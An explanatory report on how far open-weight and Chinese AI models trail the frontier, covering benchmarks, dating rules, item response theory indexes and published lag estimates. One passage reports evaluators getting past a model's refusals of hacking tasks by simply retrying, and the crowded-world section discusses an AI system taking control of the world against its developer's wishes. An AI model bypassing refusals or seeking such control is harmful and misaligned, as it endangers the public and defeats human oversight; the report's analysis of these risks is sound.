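# How Far Trailing and Open-Weight AI Models Lag the Frontier

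## Frontier models, open weights and the question of rivals

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. A few companies, currently all American, advance it, and other developers reach the same level some months later. A trailing model's lag is the time since the frontier was at that model's level. If a model released in December performs as well as the best model of the previous August, its lag is four months. Government institutes, research groups and independent analysts have estimated these lags, and their figures differ by a factor of four or more.

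"Model" here means a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and code. It can answer questions, write software and, when working as an "agent", use other programs to carry out tasks with many steps. Unless stated otherwise, the frontier includes only models that the public can use. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the best model may be one that outsiders cannot yet measure.

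### Open-weight and closed models

Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

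Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves "open-source" for models whose code and training process are freely available as well as the weights. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard definition of open source and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. A company that downloads such a model can use and adapt it, but does not get the information needed to build the next one.

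Publishing a model's weights also moves control from the developer to the user. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its maker, and that the maker cannot later change or withdraw it. The maker therefore can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban abusers or add missing safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because people with the weights can often undo it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task when AISI tested its hacking skills, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

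An open-weight model can be free to download but hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, many times what a single graphics processor can hold.

### Benchmarks and training compute

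A benchmark compares models by giving them the same tasks and scoring them by the same rule. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. Each attempt is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, and it scores zero if it fails any essential check. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. To convert this 18-point gap into a time lag, one must also know when the best frontier score was 28%.

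Since any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, analysts combine several into an index. The fifth version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index uses nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to four areas: office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The choice of benchmarks greatly affects the result. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the index and 12 points behind in the new one, which relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance. Points in the two versions are not exactly comparable, but the open-weight models clearly did worse on the new tests.

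A score also depends on how much computation the model may use while it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts the main stage of training at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Compute is an input to training, while benchmark scores measure the result, so one can change without the other. AISI attributes progress in general-purpose AI largely to more computing power, better algorithms, and more and better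 data. A developer with less compute can make up some of the difference with algorithms and data.

### The leading and trailing developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and all three keep their best ones closed. Their order depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a ranking from 17 November, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Fable 5.2 and Astra also lead the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. But when Hong tested them and four other models on Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable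 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. Their main developers are DeepSeek; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes GLM; and Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many open-weight models. The lead among them changes often. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had evaluated. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a month later. CAISI had already said in November 2025, after testing an earlier Kimi model, that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

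By December Moonshot was ahead again, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323.

Ergo had then been out for two days. American companies had released fewer strong open-weight models than Chinese companies had, though Mozilla noted in September that a major US lab had just started releasing them again, and Meta now offers Muse Spark Open alongside its other Muse models. Amazon (2026) published a comparison in which Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of nine public benchmarks but beat it, 65 to 59, on a set of software tasks that Amazon had written and kept out of its training data.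 Amazon ran this test itself. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 on the same tasks.

Open-weight, Chinese and trailing models are overlapping but distinct groups. Amazon is American and publishes weights, and a closed developer trails whenever its best model is below the frontier. Epoch AI and CAISI therefore measure different gaps: Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, and CAISI estimates how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The same few models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek often determine both estimates.

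### Who uses the estimates

Businesses want to know how much capability they give up by running a model themselves. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models attract businesses partly because they offer more control. Amazon reports that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI found that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the same number of tokens. A business may face a longer lag than the published one, because the largest open-weight models need several servers. Mozilla calculated that the best model able to run on one server scored ten index points below the top, and the best able to run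 on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below.

People who defend computer systems use the lag to measure how long they have to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, its developer can restrict who uses it and give defenders a head start. Once an open-weight model has the same skill, attackers have it too, and nobody can recall the copies of the model. In October 2026, researchers listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could already build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

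Governments track the lag as a measure of national position. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared. The model overtook Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a public ranking of chatbots. The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Within weeks, officials had conflicting evidence about whether the American lead had nearly vanished.

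The value of a national lead is disputed. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts two views of what would happen if one country were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until the advantage wears away, so a lag of eight months would be a temporary inconvenience. On the other, the leader uses its early gains to entrench itself and rivals never regain the ability to compete, so the same lag could decide the contest.

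### The crowded-world argument

The same question arises in a more extreme form in writing on AI risk. Some researchers fear that one developer, or one AI system acting against its developer's wishes, could become so much more powerful than everyone else that nobody could stop it from taking control of the world. A common reply, the crowded-world argument, is that many developers build AI at the same time and buy from, learn from and steal from one another, so whenever one reaches a new level, others are only slightly below it. On this view, if the leader tried to seize control, the others could resist, alone or in a coalition, and the attempt would fail.

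The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes a version of this reasoning, and argues against it, in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In his paraphrase, its proponents expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread over many projects and factions. They think the leader will always have competitors that are "only slightly less powerful", and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front.

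This conclusion depends on how close the next developers are to the leader, not on how many there are. A hundred companies ten years behind would have no means to resist the leader, whereas a single company one week behind might be enough. The measured lag is the most direct public evidence of whether rivals are only *slightly* less powerful. It is incomplete evidence, since a rival needs chips, money and access to its own best models as well as good test scores.

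How much a lag matters also depends on the pace of progress. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on AGI safety, distinguishes a unipolar outcome, in which one system defeats all the others, from a multipolar one, in which several survive. The outcome depends partly on how much power the first system can gain before the second arrives. With a four-month lag, the first system could gain much more power if capabilities grow fast than if they grow slowly.

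Published estimates of the lag differ. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and later found a lag of six to seven months on hacking alone. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025. Different models, dates and skills explain some of this spread, but the gap between two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to explain. DeepSeek's published benchmark results showed the model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested the same model in the month of its release and found it level with one released eight months earlier.

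## What it means to be months behind

A trailing model's lag on a test is the time between the date a frontier model first matched or beat its score and the date of the comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which charts open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, measures lag this way. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

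To calculate a lag, analysts first have to decide which test provides S, which events determine D and T, and how close two scores must be to count as equal. Analysts make these choices differently, which can more than double the lag calculated for the same model.

### Time lags and score gaps

Using Epoch AI's capability index, *how far do open weights trail the frontier* plots two rising lines, one for the best closed-model score to date and a lower one for the best open-weight score. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months. The vertical distance is the score gap, the difference between the two scores on the same date. The lines can stand for any two groups. The same analysis compares OpenAI with Anthropic, and the lag changes sign whenever one company overtakes the other.

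A score gap can be calculated from just two scores from the same day. But a point has no fixed meaning outside its own scale, so the open-weight gap could go from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind a newer leader in December. That index has larger numbers because Artificial Analysis builds it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Points on the two indexes therefore can't be compared directly.

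Most headlines give the lag in months because a month is the same length whatever scale is used to measure capability, but a lag in months doesn't show how much the frontier improved in that time. Epoch AI found an average score gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Yet Epoch AI's average lag over the same period was four months, partly because it treats a statistical tie as a match, so an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still somewhat lower.

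### Which dates count

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much depends on D. It scored 337 on the Progress Index. The first public model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*, 2026). Moonshot launched Kimi on 23 October (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), but that day people could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and Raschka gives that as their release date. The next morning, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

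| Date of comparison | What happened | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot offered the model through its own service | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot published the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka compared the leading models | 93 |

All three figures are correct. The 52-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot matched an American company, since the model plainly existed by 23 October. The 64-day figure measures how soon hospitals or hackers could run a model of this level on their own machines. The 93-day figure is the age, in early December, of the best capability anyone could download.

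The twelve days between launch and publication also affected the score gap. When Artificial Analysis introduced the new version of its index on 27 October, it listed Kimi as the best open-weight model, with 46 points, and noted that the weights were not yet out. The best models that people could download scored 32. Open-weight models were therefore 12 points behind the leader if one counted Kimi, whose weights Moonshot had promised to release, and 26 points behind if one did not.

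Once a model is out, its lag grows by a day every day. The lag of open-weight models as a group grows in the same way until someone releases a better one, and then it drops. Amazon's Ergo did not lower it on 1 December, because Ergo scored below Kimi. A chart that shows each record-setting model on its release day therefore shows only the low points. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every three months and is always three months behind on its first day. By the eve of the next release, it is six months behind. From the same data, an analyst who plots releases would report a lag of three months, and one who averages over all days would report four and a half. *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots releases, and includes only the 23 models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open-weight model. Epoch AI averages over days.

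The starting date T can be just as uncertain. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's data include both dates, which are 117 days apart, so a rival that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if the count began at the announcement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but according to Vonk, it went offline three days later under a US government directive. Raschka's figures still count from 9 June. A rule that required lasting public access would start the count later and give Fable 5's rivals a shorter lag.

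### Which scores count as a match

The frontier rises in steps, one for each new leading model, and a trailing model's score usually falls between two steps. Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched *or exceeded* the trailing model, which is the upper step. Kimi's score of 337 was higher than that of any model the public could use before 1 September. It was no higher than Fable 5.1's score and may have been slightly below it.

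A stricter rule would compare the trailing model only with a frontier model it had beaten. If Kimi fell even slightly short of Fable 5.1, the comparison would be with an earlier model, possibly Fable 5, and the lag on 4 November could be as much as 148 days instead of 64.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether an agent can complete programming tasks in a computer's command line. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, Kimi scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. When Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark, Kimi scored 67% and came first among all the models it measured. Whether Kimi lagged therefore depended on which results were used, and the 0.7-point difference in Moonshot's comparison is too small to support a conclusion.

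Analysts can make the measured lag more stable by treating scores within the margin of error as equal, but this also shortens the lag by counting some slightly weaker models as having caught up. Epoch AI's average of four months would have been six if it had required a strictly higher score.

A lag applies only to the test used to measure it, even if the measurement is perfect. Kimi may have been level with the frontier on Terminal-Bench, but on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The mix of tests in an index therefore determines which closed model becomes the reference point. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Kimi scored 55 on the older version of the Intelligence Index, above Fable 5.1 at 53 and below Opus 5.5 at 58. Because Kimi had already passed Fable 5.1 on that version, its lag there would have to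 be counted from the release of a different model.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

All the lags above are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time a trailing developer will need to reach *today's* frontier. This is often the figure people want, because they could use it to predict how long only a few developers will have a new capability, but nobody can measure it until the trailing developer reaches that frontier.

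The forward-looking lag for Claude Fable 5 was unknown when Anthropic released the model on 9 June, but it is now partly known. Kimi K3.1 Pro was above Fable 5's score on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November. Open-weight models therefore took at most 148 days to reach that score, and less if another open-weight model got there first. Looking backward, the same Kimi release was 64 days behind, meaning that closed models had first reached Kimi's own score 64 days earlier. The two lags differ because Kimi's score is higher than Fable 5's, and closed models reached it later.

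Turning a backward-looking lag into a forecast requires an assumption about how fast the trailing developers will progress. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* uses the backward-looking definition, and its title is a forecast. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

### Timing how long each gap lasts

Ihle (2026) tracks individual scores rather than whole models, comparing open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to pass some of them. The lag at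 those thresholds was 130 days, or about 4.3 months, which is also the lag that Raschka finds for R1 on the Progress Index.

The method compares scores only within a benchmark, so it does not need a common scale. It produced about 110 measurements. It tends to give longer lags than the formula D − T because one release can stop several clocks. If the Progress Index had thresholds at Kimi's score and at Fable 5's, Kimi's weights would have stopped one clock at 64 days and another at 148, unless another open-weight model had already stopped the second. Raschka reports only the shorter time, while Ihle would include both in the average.

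No benchmark has results for every model, so the recorded date when a frontier or open-weight model first passed a threshold can be too late. If an open-weight model released in March would have passed but wasn't tested, and the first one tested that did pass came out in July, the gap looks four months too long. Ihle discards a measurement when an untested model would probably have changed it substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements first, and Ihle then restored some of the measurements it had rejected.

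Lags that have not yet ended need more care. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes one on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after OpenAI's o1 set a new level there, no open-weight model had matched it. An average of completed lags leaves this one out, even though it was already known to be long.

The omission can create a false trend. Suppose half of all gaps last three months and half last twelve, so the true average is seven and a half. Of the gaps that opened within the past six months, only the three-month ones can have closed. An analyst who sorts gaps by opening date and averages the finished ones will get three months for the latest period and wrongly conclude that trailing developers have sped up. Ihle instead sorts gaps by the date they closed. Both short and long gaps closed this month, as they did a year ago, so the two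 periods are comparable. However, this method is slow to show a slowdown. If open-weight developers need two years to pass some threshold, that gap enters the average only when the two years are over.

Luck also affects the date from which a lag is measured. A benchmark score depends partly on ability and partly on chance, and the first model to pass a threshold has often scored above its true level. A model whose true level is 58%, with random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points, has about a 25% chance of scoring above 60% in a single test. If five companies each have a model at that same level, there is about a 77% chance that at least one of them will score above 60%, even though none has a true level that high.

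Lucky scores also make open-weight models appear to catch up too early, which shortens the measured lag. The two errors would roughly cancel if benchmarks tested equal numbers of open and closed models. Most test more closed models, so closed models have more chances at a lucky score and the lag looks longer than it is. An index fitted to many benchmarks is less affected, since a model is unlikely to be lucky on all of them.

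### When the frontier jumps

The backward-looking lag does not depend on how far ahead the leader is now, and better data cannot change that. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the same index, 9 points above GLM-5.2. The lag would have been the same without Fable 5, because it depended only on when a closed model had first scored 51.

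A made-up case shows how long such a jump can stay hidden. Suppose the leader and the trailing developers both gain 2 points a month, with the trailing developers four months behind. On 1 June the leader releases a model 12 points better than its last one, and after that both continue to gain 2 points a month.

| Date | Frontier score | Trailing score | Score gap | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
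|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 100 | 92 | 8 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 June | 112 | 92 | 20 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1 October | 120 | 100 | 20 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1 January | 126 | 106 | 20 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 1 April | 132 | 112 | 20 | 10 months | 10 months |

The score gap and the forward-looking lag change on the day of the release, though nobody can observe the forward-looking lag yet. The backward-looking lag stays at four months all summer, because the trailing developers are still passing levels that the leader reached before the jump. It starts to rise in October and reaches ten months only in April, when they match the June model. Anyone who treated the four-month lag as a forecast in June would have expected that match in October, six months too early.

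## The lag on broad capability indexes

Averaging percentage scores is an unreliable way to combine many benchmarks into one index, because few models have been tested on every benchmark, and a model tested mostly on hard ones would get too low an average. Benchmarks also become too easy, often within a few years or even months. Once the best models all score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable, so no fixed set of benchmarks works well for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

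Schools face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams, and they solved it with item response theory. Artificial Analysis uses this method for the Progress Index, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### One scale for models and benchmarks

In its simplest form, item response theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the test-taker solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores.

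This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts B one unit above A. On a harder benchmark, B and a third model, C, score 27% and 50%, so C is one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, does this with many models and benchmarks at once.

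Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope α for each benchmark, so the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is σ(α(C − D)). The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
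|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models with an ECI near 145, but scores approach the maximum soon above that level. By the same formula, a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML, so WeirdML would still distinguish it from a stronger model. Each benchmark's weight comes from the fit rather than being set by hand, and it is greatest when the benchmark's slope is steep and its difficulty is close to the model's level. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

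Only differences on such a scale have meaning, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In principle, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an 8-point gap would correspond to tasks about three times as long.

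### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI first estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by three months on average since January 2023, with a score gap of about 7 points. In May 2026 it repeated the estimate for 1 January to 28 May and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap.

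For each day covered by the May estimate, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to test whether a closed model is significantly better than an open-weight one. It randomly resamples the benchmark results with replacement, refits the whole index, and repeats the process many times. It treats the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, which is a generous threshold.

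Epoch AI later published probabilities that show how such a rule sorts models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. With a 5% threshold, Opus 5.5 would count as level with Astra and Fable 5.1 would count as behind.

### Kimi K2.6 as an example

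Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model has an ECI of 151.60 in Epoch AI's May data. The table compares it with closed models that had set or approached the frontier over the previous nine months. For each one, the last column shows what Kimi's lag would be on the day of Kimi's release if that model were the earliest closed model to count as better.

| Closed model | Release | ECI | Points above Kimi K2.6 | Resulting lag |
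|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | −1.60 | none: Kimi scored higher |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 1.85 | 153 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 2.59 | 130 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 4.29 | 74 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 6.13 | 46 days |

If Kimi must score strictly higher to count as having caught up, its lag is 153 days, or five months, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 came out 256 days before Kimi, but the lag isn't measured from that release because GPT-5's level was still roughly the best available until November.

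Under the bootstrap rule, a lead of 1.85 points may be too small to count. If so, the lag is measured from a later model and shrinks to 130 days or even 74. The same scores can therefore produce an average lag of six months under the strict rule and four under the looser one.

The separate error ranges are not enough to identify which model was the first to be clearly better. Kimi's range, 148.44 to 159.28, mostly overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, 150.79 to 161.36. But much of that uncertainty is common to both models. Leaving a benchmark out of a refit may move both scores in the same direction and barely change the difference between them. Epoch AI therefore compares the two models within each refit.

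By 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's window, the lag under the strict rule had grown to 191 days. The score gap had also widened, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 159.35, three days after Kimi K2.6 was released. That put the closed frontier 7.75 points ahead, close to the average for the period.

The score gap gives a rough check on the lag. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, a gap of 8 points takes about seven months to cover, and the interval of 7 to 11 points takes six to nine months. This is closer to the strict rule's six months than to the headline figure of four. The four-month figure is best read as the time since closed models were last *plausibly* no better, and six months or a little more as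 the best guess for the lag at equal scores.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index cannot include unreleased models. It also currently leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had no ECI in the May data, a month after its release.

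The lag on the same index is longer when models are grouped by country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is longer than the open-weight lag partly because American companies also publish weights. In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was ahead of the leading Chinese open-weight models, so it shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

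### How stable the scores are

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, a model's ECI can change when other models or benchmarks enter the data. Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.84 in the data for the October 2025 estimate and 140.60 in the data for May 2026. The scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, so the gap between the two models fell from about 15 points to about 9, though neither model changed. Between those dates, Epoch AI had added results and begun publishing one score per model instead of one for each setting.

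The 7-point gap of 2025 and the 8-point gap of 2026 are therefore on slightly different scales, so the difference between them is weak evidence that the gap widened. Lags in months are less affected because they depend mainly on how the models rank, and stretching or compressing the whole scale doesn't change the ranking.

Scores kept changing in the autumn. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. By 11 November it was 169. Around that time Epoch AI replaced its fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

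Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method has a weakness at the top of the scale. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. Results on other benchmarks limit the effect of this choice on any one model, but the newest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and their order determines the lag.

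### Estimates since May

The closed frontier has risen quickly since Epoch AI's May estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in the May data. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the rise would have been about 8 points. Refitting may explain a few of the extra points, but Bogaart and colleagues also place Fable 5.2 above the trend. A backward-looking lag would not yet show this jump.

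The most detailed later estimate on the ECI is unofficial. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3 just after Moonshot announced it on 16 July. Epoch AI had not yet scored the model, so scaling01 used the eight or so benchmark results then available to calculate a score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score is between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The same calculation on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

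scaling01 attributes the difference to the choice and weighting of tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. The ECI also drew on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Before those results arrived, scaling01 had tried to predict Kimi K3's ECI from its Intelligence Index score, using the usual relation between the two indexes. The prediction was 158.3, almost 3 points too high. At 14 points a year, 3 points are worth two and a half months.

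scaling01 prefers the ECI because it measures general capability, and describes the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Both are reasonable things to measure. A software company choosing a model may care more about the shorter lag, while someone asking whether Moonshot could do everything that OpenAI could do in March should look at the longer one.

Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index on the day its weights came out. That is between scaling01's two figures, though scaling01 counts from the announcement. In the same series, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December.

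Llama's 71-day lag is counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch AI's October 2025 data give the same date, with Llama at 128.05 and GPT-4o at 128.42. The two indexes can therefore agree closely when a model's strengths are spread evenly.

Ergo's 175-day lag does not belong in the same series as the other four, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it. Without Ergo, the lags are, in order, 71, 130, 95 and 64 days. The latest is the shortest, but only by a week compared with the first, and four releases over more than two years are too few to establish a trend.

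### Benchmarks and their eras

Fitting a single trend to several years of benchmark results may be a mistake. In the SemiAnalysis report *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark is informative only for the models of a particular period. People design a test to distinguish current models, developers improve their scores until the test is too easy, and everyone moves on to another. Primary-school arithmetic problems were informative in 2023, but they don't measure how well an agent can write software over several hours.

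SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a different set of four benchmarks for each. The "early scaling" benchmarks test short questions, word problems and small programming tasks. The "reasoning" benchmarks test competition mathematics and expert-level questions, and the "agentic" benchmarks test long tasks in coding, research and office work. Within each era, SemiAnalysis scales each benchmark so that the best result is 100, averages the four scores, and measures how long open-weight models took to pass the first notable closed model.

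| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The 20 months start from the launch of GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT in November 2022. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. These are forward-looking lags, measured after the fact, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's or Raschka's figures. They are still useful for showing how long a new kind of capability stayed with closed developers.

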